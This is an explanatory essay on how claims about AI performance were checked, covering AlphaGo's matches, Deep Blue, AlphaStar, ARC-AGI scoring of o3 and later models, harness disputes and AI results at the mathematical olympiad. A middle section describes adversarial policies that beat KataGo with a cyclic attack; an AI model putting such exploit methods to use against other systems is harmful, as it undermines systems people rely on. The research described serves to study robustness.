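The match showed that AlphaGo could beat Lee, but it left outsiders unsure how much computing power this took. AlphaGo ran on Google's servers in the United States, and the audience could not see what they were doing. According to one account, AlphaGo used about as much computing power as it had against Fan, which was 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics chips. Another account gives 1,920 processors and 280 graphics chips. Google later stated that it had also used chips of its own design.

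Viewers also could not rule out human help. In the same forum discussion, *Mission Control Room*, RobertJasiek asked whether officials had supervised DeepMind's control room at the hotel or its data centres. He did not accuse anyone, but thought a tournament director should at least try to supervise them. Nobody in the discussion knew of any such supervision. One member pointed out that there was no easy way to check unless DeepMind handed over its data and calculations afterwards.

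Some later Go programs that anyone can download and run at home now play better than any professional, so a human helper isn't needed to explain AlphaGo's victory. An ordinary professional hidden in the control room would not have been enough anyway, because only a handful of people could have beaten Lee 4–1. Others thought cheating unlikely because Google would not keep the prize money, but this is a weak argument, since the publicity was worth far more to the company than $1 million.

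### What five games can show

Suppose that AlphaGo had the same chance *p* of winning each game and that the games were independent. The chance of exactly four wins in five is then

5 × *p*⁴ × (1 − *p*)

because the single loss could come in any of the five games. The chance of at least four wins is this number plus *p*⁵. For an even player, *p* is 0.5 and the result is 5/32 + 1/32 = 18.75%. A program exactly as good as Lee would therefore have done at least this well in almost one match out of five.

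| AlphaGo's chance of winning each game | Chance of a 4–1 win | Chance of at least four wins |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.045% | 0.046% |
| 50% | 15.6% | 18.75% |
| 90% | 32.8% | 91.9% |
| 99% | 4.8% | 99.9% |

The 4–1 score is weak evidence that AlphaGo was better than Lee and not just his equal, because it is only 2.1 times as likely if AlphaGo wins 90% of its games as if it wins 50%. But the score is 729 times as likely if AlphaGo wins 90% as if it wins 10%, which was the top of the range that professionals had given. Someone who thought the 10% figure 99 times as probable as the 90% figure before the match should think the 90% figure about seven times as probable as the other after it.

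AlphaGo's 4–1 win is evidence against the idea that this version was almost unbeatable for Lee. A program that wins 99% of its games against him is about a third as likely to produce that score as one that wins half.

The assumption that the games were independent is only roughly right, because Lee could learn about AlphaGo as the match went on. Michael Redmond, an American professional, thought Lee didn't play in his true style until the third game. Song Taegon, a Korean professional, thought Lee could read AlphaGo better by the fourth. If they were right, the first two games understate how well Lee could do against AlphaGo.

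Lee's ranking also limits what the match proved. He had been the strongest player of the previous decade but was no longer top-ranked, although AFP called him the human number one. After the match, DW reported that the Go Ratings website placed AlphaGo fourth in the world, one position above Lee.

### The 60 online wins and Ke Jie

Stronger statistical evidence came around New Year 2017. An unidentified player, using the account names Magister and Master, won 60 games in a row on two Asian Go servers against leading professionals, including Ke Jie. Hassabis then revealed that the player was a new version of AlphaGo. A program with a 90% chance of winning each game would win 60 in a row only about once in 550 attempts, and even one with a 95% chance would do so less than 5% of the time.

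These games were much faster than Lee's, usually with well under a minute per move, which probably helped the program. DeepMind also didn't reveal the player's identity until the end, so it could have kept quiet about a bad result. Hiding failures can make a mediocre player look good over five games, but it can't plausibly explain 60 straight wins.

In May 2017, AlphaGo played Ke Jie at a slower pace in Wuzhen, China, at an event that the Chinese Go Association and a provincial sports authority organised with Google. It won all three games. An evenly matched player would do so one time in eight, so the score alone proves little, but it added to the evidence from the 60 earlier wins, and Ke was the best-ranked opponent available. AlphaGo won the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. It picks the move with the best chance of winning, regardless of the margin, so the close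 score doesn't mean that Ke nearly won. AlphaGo ran on a single machine with four of Google's chips, so its strength no longer depended on a large group of computers.

The two results leave little doubt that AlphaGo had become stronger than any human player in normal competition. They are weaker evidence of how strong the version that beat Lee was, because DeepMind improved the program after that match.

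### Three comparable contests

AlphaGo's match against Fan Hui in October 2015 had an independent referee, which the Lee match lacked. The referee, British Go Association treasurer Toby Manning, writes in the Go Journal supplement that DeepMind asked him to sign a non-disclosure agreement before telling him what the job was. To keep him independent, the company did not pay him but agreed to sponsor the 2016 London Open, a Go tournament. A DeepMind employee placed the program's stones and another representative pressed the clock. In the British Go Association's *Major Step Forward in Artificial Intelligence*, Manning said the games took place under "full tournament conditions".

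The match was also held privately, at DeepMind's London offices, and the public learned of it more than three months later, when the scientific paper on AlphaGo was published. Manning warns that his report may contain errors because he did not write everything down at the time. He gives AlphaGo's margin in the first game as 1.5 points, while the published record has 2.5.

AlphaGo's famous 5–0 score covers only the formal games, played in the mornings with an hour per player plus overtime. In the afternoons, AlphaGo and Fan played five informal games with no more than 30 seconds per move, and Fan won two of them, making the total 8–2. Fan did better in the faster games, although he had expected more time to help him. Although the scientific paper gave both scores, a reader who knows only the 5–0 would overestimate the program. Manning could vouch for how each game went, but he did not control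 when the public heard about the match or which score became famous.

IBM hosted the public chess match between its computer Deep Blue and the world champion Garry Kasparov in New York in May 1997. Deep Blue won 3½–2½, with two wins, one loss and three draws. Kasparov suspected human intervention after the second game, in which the computer made a move he thought too subtle for a machine. He asked to see the logs of its calculations. IBM refused at first but published them later. It also turned down a rematch and retired the machine.

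The rules let IBM's team change Deep Blue between games, which made it harder to say what kind of human help would have counted as cheating. The score was also weaker evidence than AlphaGo's. Deep Blue won two of the three games that weren't drawn, and an evenly matched player would do at least that well half the time. Chess programs on ordinary computers soon became stronger than any human, which confirmed that a machine could beat the best players without help, but no further match showed how good Deep Blue had been. The evidence for AlphaGo is better because DeepMind kept testing it against new opponents.

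DeepMind learned more about fair conditions with AlphaStar, its program for StarCraft II, a video game in which players build bases and command armies in real time. In January 2019 it showed recordings of AlphaStar beating two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each. Players objected that the conditions were unfair. The program could see the whole visible map at once, while a person has to move a camera around it. In short bursts during battles, it could also give precise commands faster than a person can. The wins might have come more from speed and vision than from strategy. In a live game the same day, Komincz beat a version that had to use the camera.

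The second test took place later that year on the game's public ladder, a ranking system run by its publisher, Blizzard. AlphaStar now had to use a camera view, and DeepMind had capped its rate of actions after consulting Wünsch. It played under anonymous accounts against people who had agreed to possibly face it but did not know which matches were against it, so they had no reason to play differently than usual. AlphaStar reached the top league, Grandmaster, with each of the game's three factions and ranked above 99.8% of active players.

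This test was more convincing, though it tested a more modest claim. Ranking in the top 0.2% is impressive, but it does not mean that a program can beat the world champion. Anonymity also limited the test, because opponents who don't know they are playing a machine can't set out to find its particular weaknesses or return the next day with a plan to exploit them.

### How strong Go programs lose

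Researchers later searched for such weaknesses in KataGo, a free Go program that plays far better than any human in normal games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program they trained solely to beat KataGo. It played a fixed copy of KataGo repeatedly until it found a strategy that worked. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at strong settings, though it wasn't good at Go in the usual sense.

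The most successful method is a cyclic attack. The attacker makes a small living group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo fails to recognise that the ring is in danger until it is too late to save it, and loses the game because it loses so many stones.

The attack can succeed even if KataGo searches longer, making ten million visits, or search steps, before each move. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method and won convincingly against several top programs without a computer's help. Other programs therefore share the weakness, and exploiting it doesn't require superhuman calculation.

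KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested how well this worked. A retrained attacker won 65% of games against the December 2023 version. The developer added positions from that attack too, but another attacker won 56% of games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo was making 65,536 visits per move. The researchers also tried a different neural network design, but new attackers could beat that too.

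Against the defences, the new attackers won less often than the original had against an undefended KataGo, and the researchers think the training may have narrowed the range of attacks that work. But they found another version of the same attack each time, in positions a human player would handle easily.

AlphaGo's victories still stand, but these results show that "superhuman" can mean two things. A program may win nearly all its games against the best people when they play in the usual way, or it may be so good that no person can beat it by any method. The matches with Lee and Ke Jie were evidence for the first claim. Lee had five games to find a weakness and no copy of the program to practise on, whereas KataGo's attackers could practise for as long as they liked. No one knows whether AlphaGo could have resisted a cyclic attack, because DeepMind retired it after the Ke match and never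 released it.

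## What did ARC Prize verify about o3, and how has its test held up since?

ARC-AGI, a test that the researcher François Chollet devised in 2019, sets puzzles whose rules the solver has not met before, unlike Go, which a program can practise for as long as its developer likes. In December 2024, OpenAI's model o3 solved most of the test's hidden puzzles. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop founded that year, ran the test and scored the answers. The scores were accurate, but OpenAI had more influence over the conditions than DeepMind had at CASP, and it never released the model that ARC Prize tested.

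### The puzzles and who can see them

A task in ARC-AGI-1, the first version of the test, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out that rule and apply it to a new grid. In an invented example, each first grid contains one red cell and some scattered blue ones, and each second grid adds a red line from the red cell to the nearest edge. Every task has a different rule, though the tasks share some concepts, as Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*.

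A program marks the answers by comparing them cell by cell with the correct grids, so the score doesn't depend on a judge's leniency. Tasks with more than one test grid can earn partial credit, which is how a system can score 75.7% on 100 tasks.

"Human level" is harder to define on this test. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* cites a study in which 1,729 crowd-workers averaged 64% on the public evaluation tasks. Ten workers tried each task, and for 99% of the tasks at least one of them succeeded. Two people who tried the original private tasks scored 97% and 98%.

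ARC Prize divides its tasks by who can see them. Anyone can download the public tasks, which include a training set for practice and, in ARC-AGI-1, an evaluation set of 400. ARC Prize uses the semi-private set of 100 hidden tasks to test commercial models on the companies' own servers. The fully private set is for ARC Prize's contests, where contestants submit programs that run offline, so the tasks never reach their computers.

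### The December 2024 scores

Language models did badly on ARC-AGI-1 before o3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Programs built for the test did better, raising the contest record from 33% to 55.5% during 2024, as ARC Prize (2024) reported shortly before the o3 announcement.

ARC Prize tested o3 at two levels of test-time compute, with 6 samples per task at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher, which used about 172 times as much compute. The system had to settle on an answer without knowing which samples were right, so the samples did not count as extra tries, as they would under pass@k.

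| Tasks | Samples per task | Score | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 semi-private | 6 | 75.7% | about ±8 points |
| 100 semi-private | 1,024 | 87.5% | about ±6 points |
| 400 public | 6 | 82.8% | about ±4 points |
| 400 public | 1,024 | 91.5% | about ±3 points |

The margins come from a standard formula, which treats the tasks as a random sample of all the similar tasks ARC Prize might have written. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the standard error is

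√(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

For the first row this is √(0.757 × 0.243 / 100), or about 4.3 points, and a 95% margin is 1.96 times as wide. On another hundred tasks of the same kind, o3 could plausibly have scored anywhere from 67% to 84% at the lower level. Even 67% is far above GPT-4o's 5%, so luck with the tasks can't explain the jump.

o3 did better on the public tasks than on the hidden ones, by 7.1 points at the lower level and 4 at the higher. Chance alone could produce gaps of this size, since the 95% margins for the two differences are about 9 and 7 points. The public tasks are also easier. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* therefore expects a higher public score on ARC-AGI-1, and treats scores within 10 points of each other as being in good agreement.

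The small gap between o3's scores on public and hidden tasks is evidence that it had not memorised public answers. A very large gap, such as 95% on public tasks and 40% on hidden ones, would have suggested that it had. But the small gap doesn't show that the hidden tasks were still secret, because a leak would raise the hidden score and make the gap smaller. Practice with this type of puzzle could also raise both scores without changing the gap.

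### OpenAI's part in the test

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained this o3 on 75% of the public training set, but gave no further details. ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training, so it couldn't say how much the training had helped. The rules allowed it, since ARC Prize publishes the training set for that purpose. But according to Vakde, every concept needed in the evaluation tasks also appears in the training tasks, which limits how new the hidden puzzles were to o3.

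Vakde trained a small model from scratch on ARC puzzles alone, in an hour and a half on one graphics card, and it scored 44% on the public evaluation set. A system can therefore get a moderate score on ARC-AGI-1 without broad knowledge, although o3 scored much higher.

OpenAI also chose the two compute levels. That choice couldn't turn wrong answers into right ones, and ARC Prize published both results with their costs. Only the 75.7% result qualified for the public leaderboard, which limited spending to $10,000 per run.

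The costs were less certain than the scores because OpenAI had not announced a price for o3. ARC Prize estimated the costs and revised its estimates twice. In March 2025 it used the price of another OpenAI model, o1-pro, and in December 2025 it used o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). The latest estimate for the hidden tasks is $2,680 for the lower-compute run and $456,000 for the higher-compute run, or about $27 and $4,560 per task. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

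One line of ARC Prize's cost table still appears to use the March price, listing $66,772 for 111 million tokens, or about $600 per million. At that rate, the run that qualified for the leaderboard, which used 33.5 million tokens, would have cost about $20,000, twice the limit. So whether the run qualified depended on which price ARC Prize assumed.

ARC Prize presented the scores at OpenAI's launch event, alongside chief executive Sam Altman and research head Mark Chen, and said the two organisations would work together on future benchmarks. A closer relationship can make an evaluator more enthusiastic, but it has little effect on the scores, because a program calculates them by comparing grids. ARC Prize's interpretation needs more caution. It wrote that o3 had overcome a fundamental limitation of language models and suggested that the model searched through possible chains of reasoning,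 but admitted it could only speculate about how the system worked.

ARC Prize also wrote that o3 was not artificial general intelligence (AGI), failed some very easy tasks, and might score under 30% on the next version of the test. It released o3's attempts from the high-compute run and asked outsiders to study the failures.

Access to the questions was less of a concern here than on FrontierMath, a mathematics test where OpenAI had access to most of the problems. ARC Prize couldn't see what happened on OpenAI's servers, but its *Results* lists several publicly available models that now score 98.5% on the same semi-private set, so o3's scores can be explained without hidden human help.

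### The o3 that customers received

OpenAI released a model called o3 on 16 April 2025. Six days later, ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the model scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. The drop from 75.7% to 53%, about 23 points, is too large to be due to chance.

Both sets of results were accurate because they described different systems under different conditions. OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was not the model ARC Prize had tested in December, which ARC Prize now calls o3-preview. OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and other products, and it could process images, whereas the preview handled only text. Customers also couldn't get as much test-time compute as OpenAI had used in December. OpenAI had not trained the released model directly on ARC-AGI, though its training data probably included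 some of the public tasks.

The o3 preview and the product of the same name differed in so many ways that nobody can tell from the scores how much each difference mattered. The preview scored 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at very high compute, and anyone who took that score as a description of the product was misled.

ARC Prize's account of the preview's training also became less precise. In December it said the preview was trained on 75% of the public training set, but in April it said 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset", which could include evaluation tasks. The earlier wording is probably more reliable.

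At its high setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82% of those right. ARC Prize refused to count this as a score because earlier answers were more often correct, and o3 also tended to fail the missing tasks at lower settings. The 82% therefore described its performance on the easier part of the test. At the medium setting, seven answers were missing, and ARC Prize counted them as wrong. Even if all seven had been right, the score would have been at most 60%.

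ARC Prize launched ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. It has the same format as the first set of puzzles, but the tasks combine more rules and often require the solver to work out what a symbol stands for. ARC Prize kept only tasks that at least two people had solved within two attempts. The released o3 scored 1.9% at its low setting and 2.9% at medium, so its ability to solve the first set hardly carried over to these harder puzzles.

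### The Verified programme

In November 2025, ARC Prize introduced ARC Prize Verified, a programme that certifies scores on its hidden tasks. Developers had been announcing their own ARC-AGI scores using different tasks and prompts, so readers couldn't compare them. ARC Prize also recruited a panel of academics to review its general approach, though the panel doesn't check every result.

At the same time, five AI companies became donors. ARC Prize says donors get no special access to hidden tasks and no say over what it tests or publishes. Staff and board members with a financial or professional interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it. ARC Prize also publishes results for an unreleased model within 30 days of the model's release, so a sponsor can't hide a bad score. These rules reduce the risk of taking money from the companies it tests, but ARC Prize still has a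 reason to want good relations with all five.

ARC Prize's policy is to run each evaluation only once, so nobody can pick the best of several runs, and to spend no more than $10,000 on it. On ARC-AGI-1 and 2, it also gives models no outside tools by default, and it keeps web search off partly because a search could expose the hidden tasks.

The most important rule for secrecy is zero data retention. Before ARC Prize sends semi-private tasks to a company's servers, the company must agree not to keep them. Otherwise the tasks could end up in training data, or staff could read them and write similar ones. ARC Prize can't check that a company has deleted the tasks, because it relies on a contract rather than a technical barrier such as a secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that its owner can't look into.

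Some tasks may still leak, so ARC Prize releases a new version of the test about once a year and watches for a shrinking gap between public and hidden scores. This warning sign stops working once models approach full marks, because a system that scores 98.5% on the hidden tasks can't do much better on the public ones.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

The zero-retention rule kept a leading model off the list in June 2026. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 with a requirement to keep customers' data for 30 days to detect misuse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests and said it would publish results if it could test the model without handing over the questions.

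An exception would have left Anthropic with a copy of tasks that ARC Prize was also using to test Anthropic's competitors and future Anthropic models. Even if nobody at the company had misused the tasks, other developers would have had reason to doubt later comparisons.

Anthropic dropped its data retention requirement after business customers objected. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the change came less than three months after the requirement was introduced. The replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, is meant to give customers the same privacy as zero retention, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention*. Anthropic's *Covered Models* includes the original Fable 5 in the new arrangements.

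ARC Prize eventually scored Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Its results page lists no score on ARC-AGI-3 and gives neither the date nor the terms of the test. Some testing may have come before Anthropic changed its policy. In late July, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* cited ARC Prize as scoring "Fable-class" models at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. That test might have used only public tasks, which would not have broken the zero-retention rule. ARC Prize later listed a newer model, Fable 5.2, on all three versions of its test.

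### A test with moves

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid puzzles with simple games. The player gets no instructions and must work out the controls, rules and goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize has made 25 games public for practice and keeps others hidden for official scores.

The score compares the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline, so a model that wins after many unnecessary actions scores lower than one that wins quickly. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean the model won half the games. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on this scale.

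ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. The models had improved a great deal, but some of the difference came from the harness.

The harness matters more here than in the earlier versions. A grid puzzle needs one answer, so the model receives everything at once. In a game, the harness calls the model again for every move, and the model can use only what the harness passes on. If the harness leaves out what the model worked out on the previous move, the model has to work it out again.

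OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that when GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the hidden games, ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model still saw a record of its moves with short notes, but not the plans behind them. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

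OpenAI reran the public games with two of its own settings. One keeps the model's reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises an overlong conversation instead of cutting off the beginning. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch at every move.

Both of those scores come from OpenAI, on games it had been able to study. This matters little when comparing one model on the same games with two harnesses, as OpenAI did, but more when comparing models from different companies. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, but ARC Prize had tested Opus 5 on hidden games.

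Readers also cannot easily correct for the difference between the public and hidden games. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and 1.4% on the hidden ones. ARC Prize explained in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* that it had deliberately made the public games easier, but its current testing policy describes them as harder.

### Which harness is fair?

ARC Prize uses a plain harness so that every model plays under the same conditions and each model's weaknesses are easy to see. It also argues that a truly general AI shouldn't need outside software to handle a new task. If a developer could add a program with built-in knowledge of how such games work, the score might reflect the programmer's insight more than the model's ability.

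OpenAI replies that no test measures a model alone. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning and sells them with that feature switched on, so a test harness that discards that reasoning measures a setup nobody would choose to use. On this view, identical conditions can be unfair because they may suit one company's model better than another's.

Chollet accepted part of this argument. The Decoder reports that he would still exclude any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but he had no objection to general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies created a "potential parity issue", but considered it acceptable as long as ARC Prize reported the settings and costs clearly.

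This distinction is sensible because keeping a model's own reasoning gives it no information about the games, whereas a list of common game rules would.

ARC Prize now has two harnesses. The standard one lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The "provider adapter" uses the company's own features for preserving reasoning and shortening long conversations. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave results for both on the hidden games:

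| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

The best scores, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter, come from different reasoning settings. At the same setting, the adapter raised the score by 36 to 60 points and made the test cheaper. With the standard harness, more reasoning raised the score a lot and lowered the cost, because the model needed fewer moves. More reasoning could add little with the adapter because scores were already near the maximum.

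These results are better evidence for OpenAI's argument than its own July experiment, because an outside evaluator ran the test on games the developer hadn't seen. Every run in the table cost more than $17,000, although ARC Prize's testing policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run.

The choice of harness can also change which model comes first. With adapters, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% and Claude Fable 5.2 scores 97.7%. With the standard harness, Fable 5.2 leads 81.2% to 70.3%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The adapter scores are more useful for choosing a model for everyday work, since customers can use the same features, while the standard scores are more useful for judging how well a model manages with little help.

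### Practising for the format

Hidden tasks stop a developer from training on the exact questions, but not from training on many similar ones. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the ARC-AGI-3 format became public, and the model scored 30.2% on the test, almost four times the previous record. The Decoder suggests that Anthropic might have trained the model on similar games, though the company has not explained the improvement.

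Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his own private set of puzzle games. It improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, there, and statistically tied with two other models. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move in a game built from familiar mechanics, but did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way.

Ning thought this pattern was consistent with training on a particular type of game. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, replied that one bad result might be an isolated setback, and that Opus 4.8 had also beaten Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games despite scoring much lower overall. Ning later agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly on Witness, but much less than on ARC-AGI-3. Neither test can show how Anthropic trained the model. Ning's results are still a reason to treat a jump on one benchmark as partly specific to that benchmark,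 even when no questions have leaked.

### The 2026 contest

ARC Prize's contests avoid the main weakness of the semi-private set because no AI company receives the tasks. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the target for 2026 was 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, within the computing limits of the contest site Kaggle. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* puts the computing budget at $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each.

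The target had seemed distant a year earlier, when the 2025 winner, a team called NVARC, scored 24.03%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). NVARC trained its system on many artificial puzzles, and the system continued to learn from examples during the test.

On 4 December 2026, ARC Prize announced that four teams had passed the 85% target. Faisal reports that Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also attributes the result to an offline run on hidden tasks. The four teams shared a $150,000 bonus for passing the target.

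Chen's score on 120 tasks has a margin of error of about 5 points. The contest attracted thousands of teams, and the winner of such a large field has usually had some luck as well as a good system. But luck is a poor explanation for the overall result, since four teams passed 85% and the previous year's best was 24%.

The companies' large models had already scored higher on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2, with GPT-6.2 at 95.8%. The contest showed that systems could do well on much smaller computing budgets and without sending questions to a company. Its results are weaker evidence of general ability, because contestants could design their systems around this one type of puzzle.

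ARC-AGI-3's games remained harder for programs under the contest's limits. The best entry, from Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%, and nobody won the $700,000 ARC-AGI-3 grand prize. ARC Prize is retiring ARC-AGI-2 from its contests and plans to launch ARC-AGI-4, with tasks that require new ideas, in early 2027.

All the winners had to publish their systems, so other researchers can test Chen's program on their own puzzles, which nobody outside OpenAI could do with the version of o3 that ARC Prize tested in 2024.

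## What do contests with new questions show?

ARC Prize has to protect its hidden tasks for as long as it uses them, but a contest with new questions needs secrecy only until it starts. A forecasting contest needs no secrecy because nobody knows the answers to its questions yet, as with the unsolved proteins in CASP. Since 2025, AI companies have reported top scores in the best-known student contests in mathematics and programming. Outsiders could usually check the answers, but they know much less about how the systems produced them.

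### Why nobody can memorise a new question

A model can't have memorised the solutions to problems written after its training ended. But people post solutions to famous contest problems soon after the exam, so a model that can search the web and starts a day late could look them up. A new problem may also resemble an old one. In the discussion below *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, a post about the 2025 mathematical olympiad, one reader found a proof by Google DeepMind so neat and unintuitive that he wondered whether an equivalent problem had been in the training data. Human contestants practise on old problems too, so some resemblance is fair.

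### The 2025 mathematical olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for students who have not yet started university. They get two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems. Each answer is a written proof worth up to seven points, so the maximum is 42. In 2024, DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points, one below the gold-medal threshold. Experts first had to translate the problems into formal languages, and the programs took up to three days.

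In July 2025, OpenAI and DeepMind each reported a score of 35 points for a model that read the problems in ordinary language and wrote its proofs within the time limit. Both models solved the first five problems and failed the sixth. Willison writes in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that only six of the 630 contestants got full marks on the sixth problem.

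It matters who marked the proofs because the score only just reached that year's gold threshold of 35 points. Losing one point for a gap in a proof would have made it a silver-medal score.

At the olympiad, officials called coordinators mark the students' work. Evan Chen, a coordinator in 2024 and 2025, explains in *IMO 2024 and 2025* (vEnhance, 2025) that coordinators set a marking scheme for each problem before the exam, covering the typical kinds of partial progress. The leaders of each national team also study their own students' solutions and then agree on the marks with the coordinators.

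Less than three weeks before the exam, Myers (2025) wrote in a forum for users of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that the coordinators who had marked the students' work on a problem should also mark the AI's. Myers added that if the AI made many attempts, it should choose which one to hand in, rather than have people pick the best of a hundred.

DeepMind came closer to this standard than OpenAI. Coordinators graded its answers by the same criteria as the students' work, according to its announcement, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025). OpenAI recruited three former IMO medallists, who marked each proof separately and had to agree on the score. They were qualified, but OpenAI had chosen them itself, and they didn't have the official marking schemes, which are confidential.

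Some of the coordinators' marking may have been less official than it sounds. *A brief perspective*, a post by one coordinator, says representatives of AI companies walked around the closing party with laptops, asking coordinators to evaluate answers on the spot. This left out the marking schemes, team leaders and discussions that keep marks consistent. The post doesn't name the companies, so its account may not apply to DeepMind's answers.

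Both companies published their proofs, so readers don't have to rely on either set of markers. One commenter on the coordinator's post worked through the answers to problems 1, 4 and 5 and expected full marks for all of them, although OpenAI's answer to problem 4 had a long stretch that made no progress. A proof is much easier to check afterwards than a game of Go or a film of a demonstration, because everything that earns the marks is on the page.

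### What the organisers could not confirm

The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed DeepMind's 35 points and praised the solutions as clear and precise. But the IMO's review did not cover the system, the underlying model or the company's processes, according to a note below the company's announcement. In a statement quoted in Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, Dolinar said the IMO could not validate how much computing power the models had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

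The public therefore has only the companies' word for most of the test conditions. OpenAI said in its announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that its model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access. DeepMind said that its model explored several solutions at once, had access to a collection of good solutions to other problems, and received general hints about how to approach olympiad problems.

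General hints are much like the coaching students get, but a hint about a particular problem can reveal the hardest step. The answer to problem 4 involved the number 6, and one commenter wrote that he would call it cheating if that number appeared anywhere in the prompt. At the time, commenters knew of no published prompts from either company.

An experiment by outsiders gives less reason to suspect secret help. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, by Huang and Yang, describes a harness that makes a model check its own proofs and repair the errors it finds. With this harness, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems. GPT-5 came out in August, after the problems were public, so its result is weaker evidence than the other two.

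Their work also shows how easily a test can include human help. According to the discussion of the coordinator's post, they first told Gemini to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Unlike the two companies, they published their prompts, so anyone could see these hints and judge how much they mattered.

### The dispute over timing

OpenAI announced its result on Saturday 19 July, shortly after the closing ceremony, while DeepMind waited until Monday. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the IMO's board had originally asked all AI companies to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received recognition. Noam Brown of OpenAI replied that a board member his team consulted had asked them only to wait until after the ceremony, and that nobody had requested a later date.

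The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025), based on a Reuters report, adds that the IMO had asked the companies working with it to publish on 28 July. Both accounts could be accurate, because OpenAI was not one of those companies. Brown said that the IMO had invited OpenAI to a version of the contest in Lean about two months earlier. The company declined because it was working on reasoning in ordinary language, and he said nobody had offered it an ordinary-language version.

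The dispute doesn't affect whether the proofs are correct. But a company that arranges its own marking can publish as soon as its markers agree, which puts pressure on competitors waiting for the official markers. The coordinator suspected that the requests at the party came from a wish to publish quickly.

### Perfect scores in 2026

A year later, two Chinese companies announced that their AI systems had scored full marks, 42 points. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, a report by news agency AFP, identifies the systems as Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 human contestants in Shanghai got full marks.

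The arrangements were clearer than in 2025. After the students had taken the exam, companies received the problems and had to submit their answers within a time limit. Xiaohongshu said that the rules prohibited human intervention and that the organisers graded the answers. Huawei said in its announcement, published by 中华网 as *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026), that the IMO had invited it to take part, and quoted Dolinar's congratulations on a perfect score. As in the year before, Dolinar commented on the solutions but did not vouch for how the system found them.

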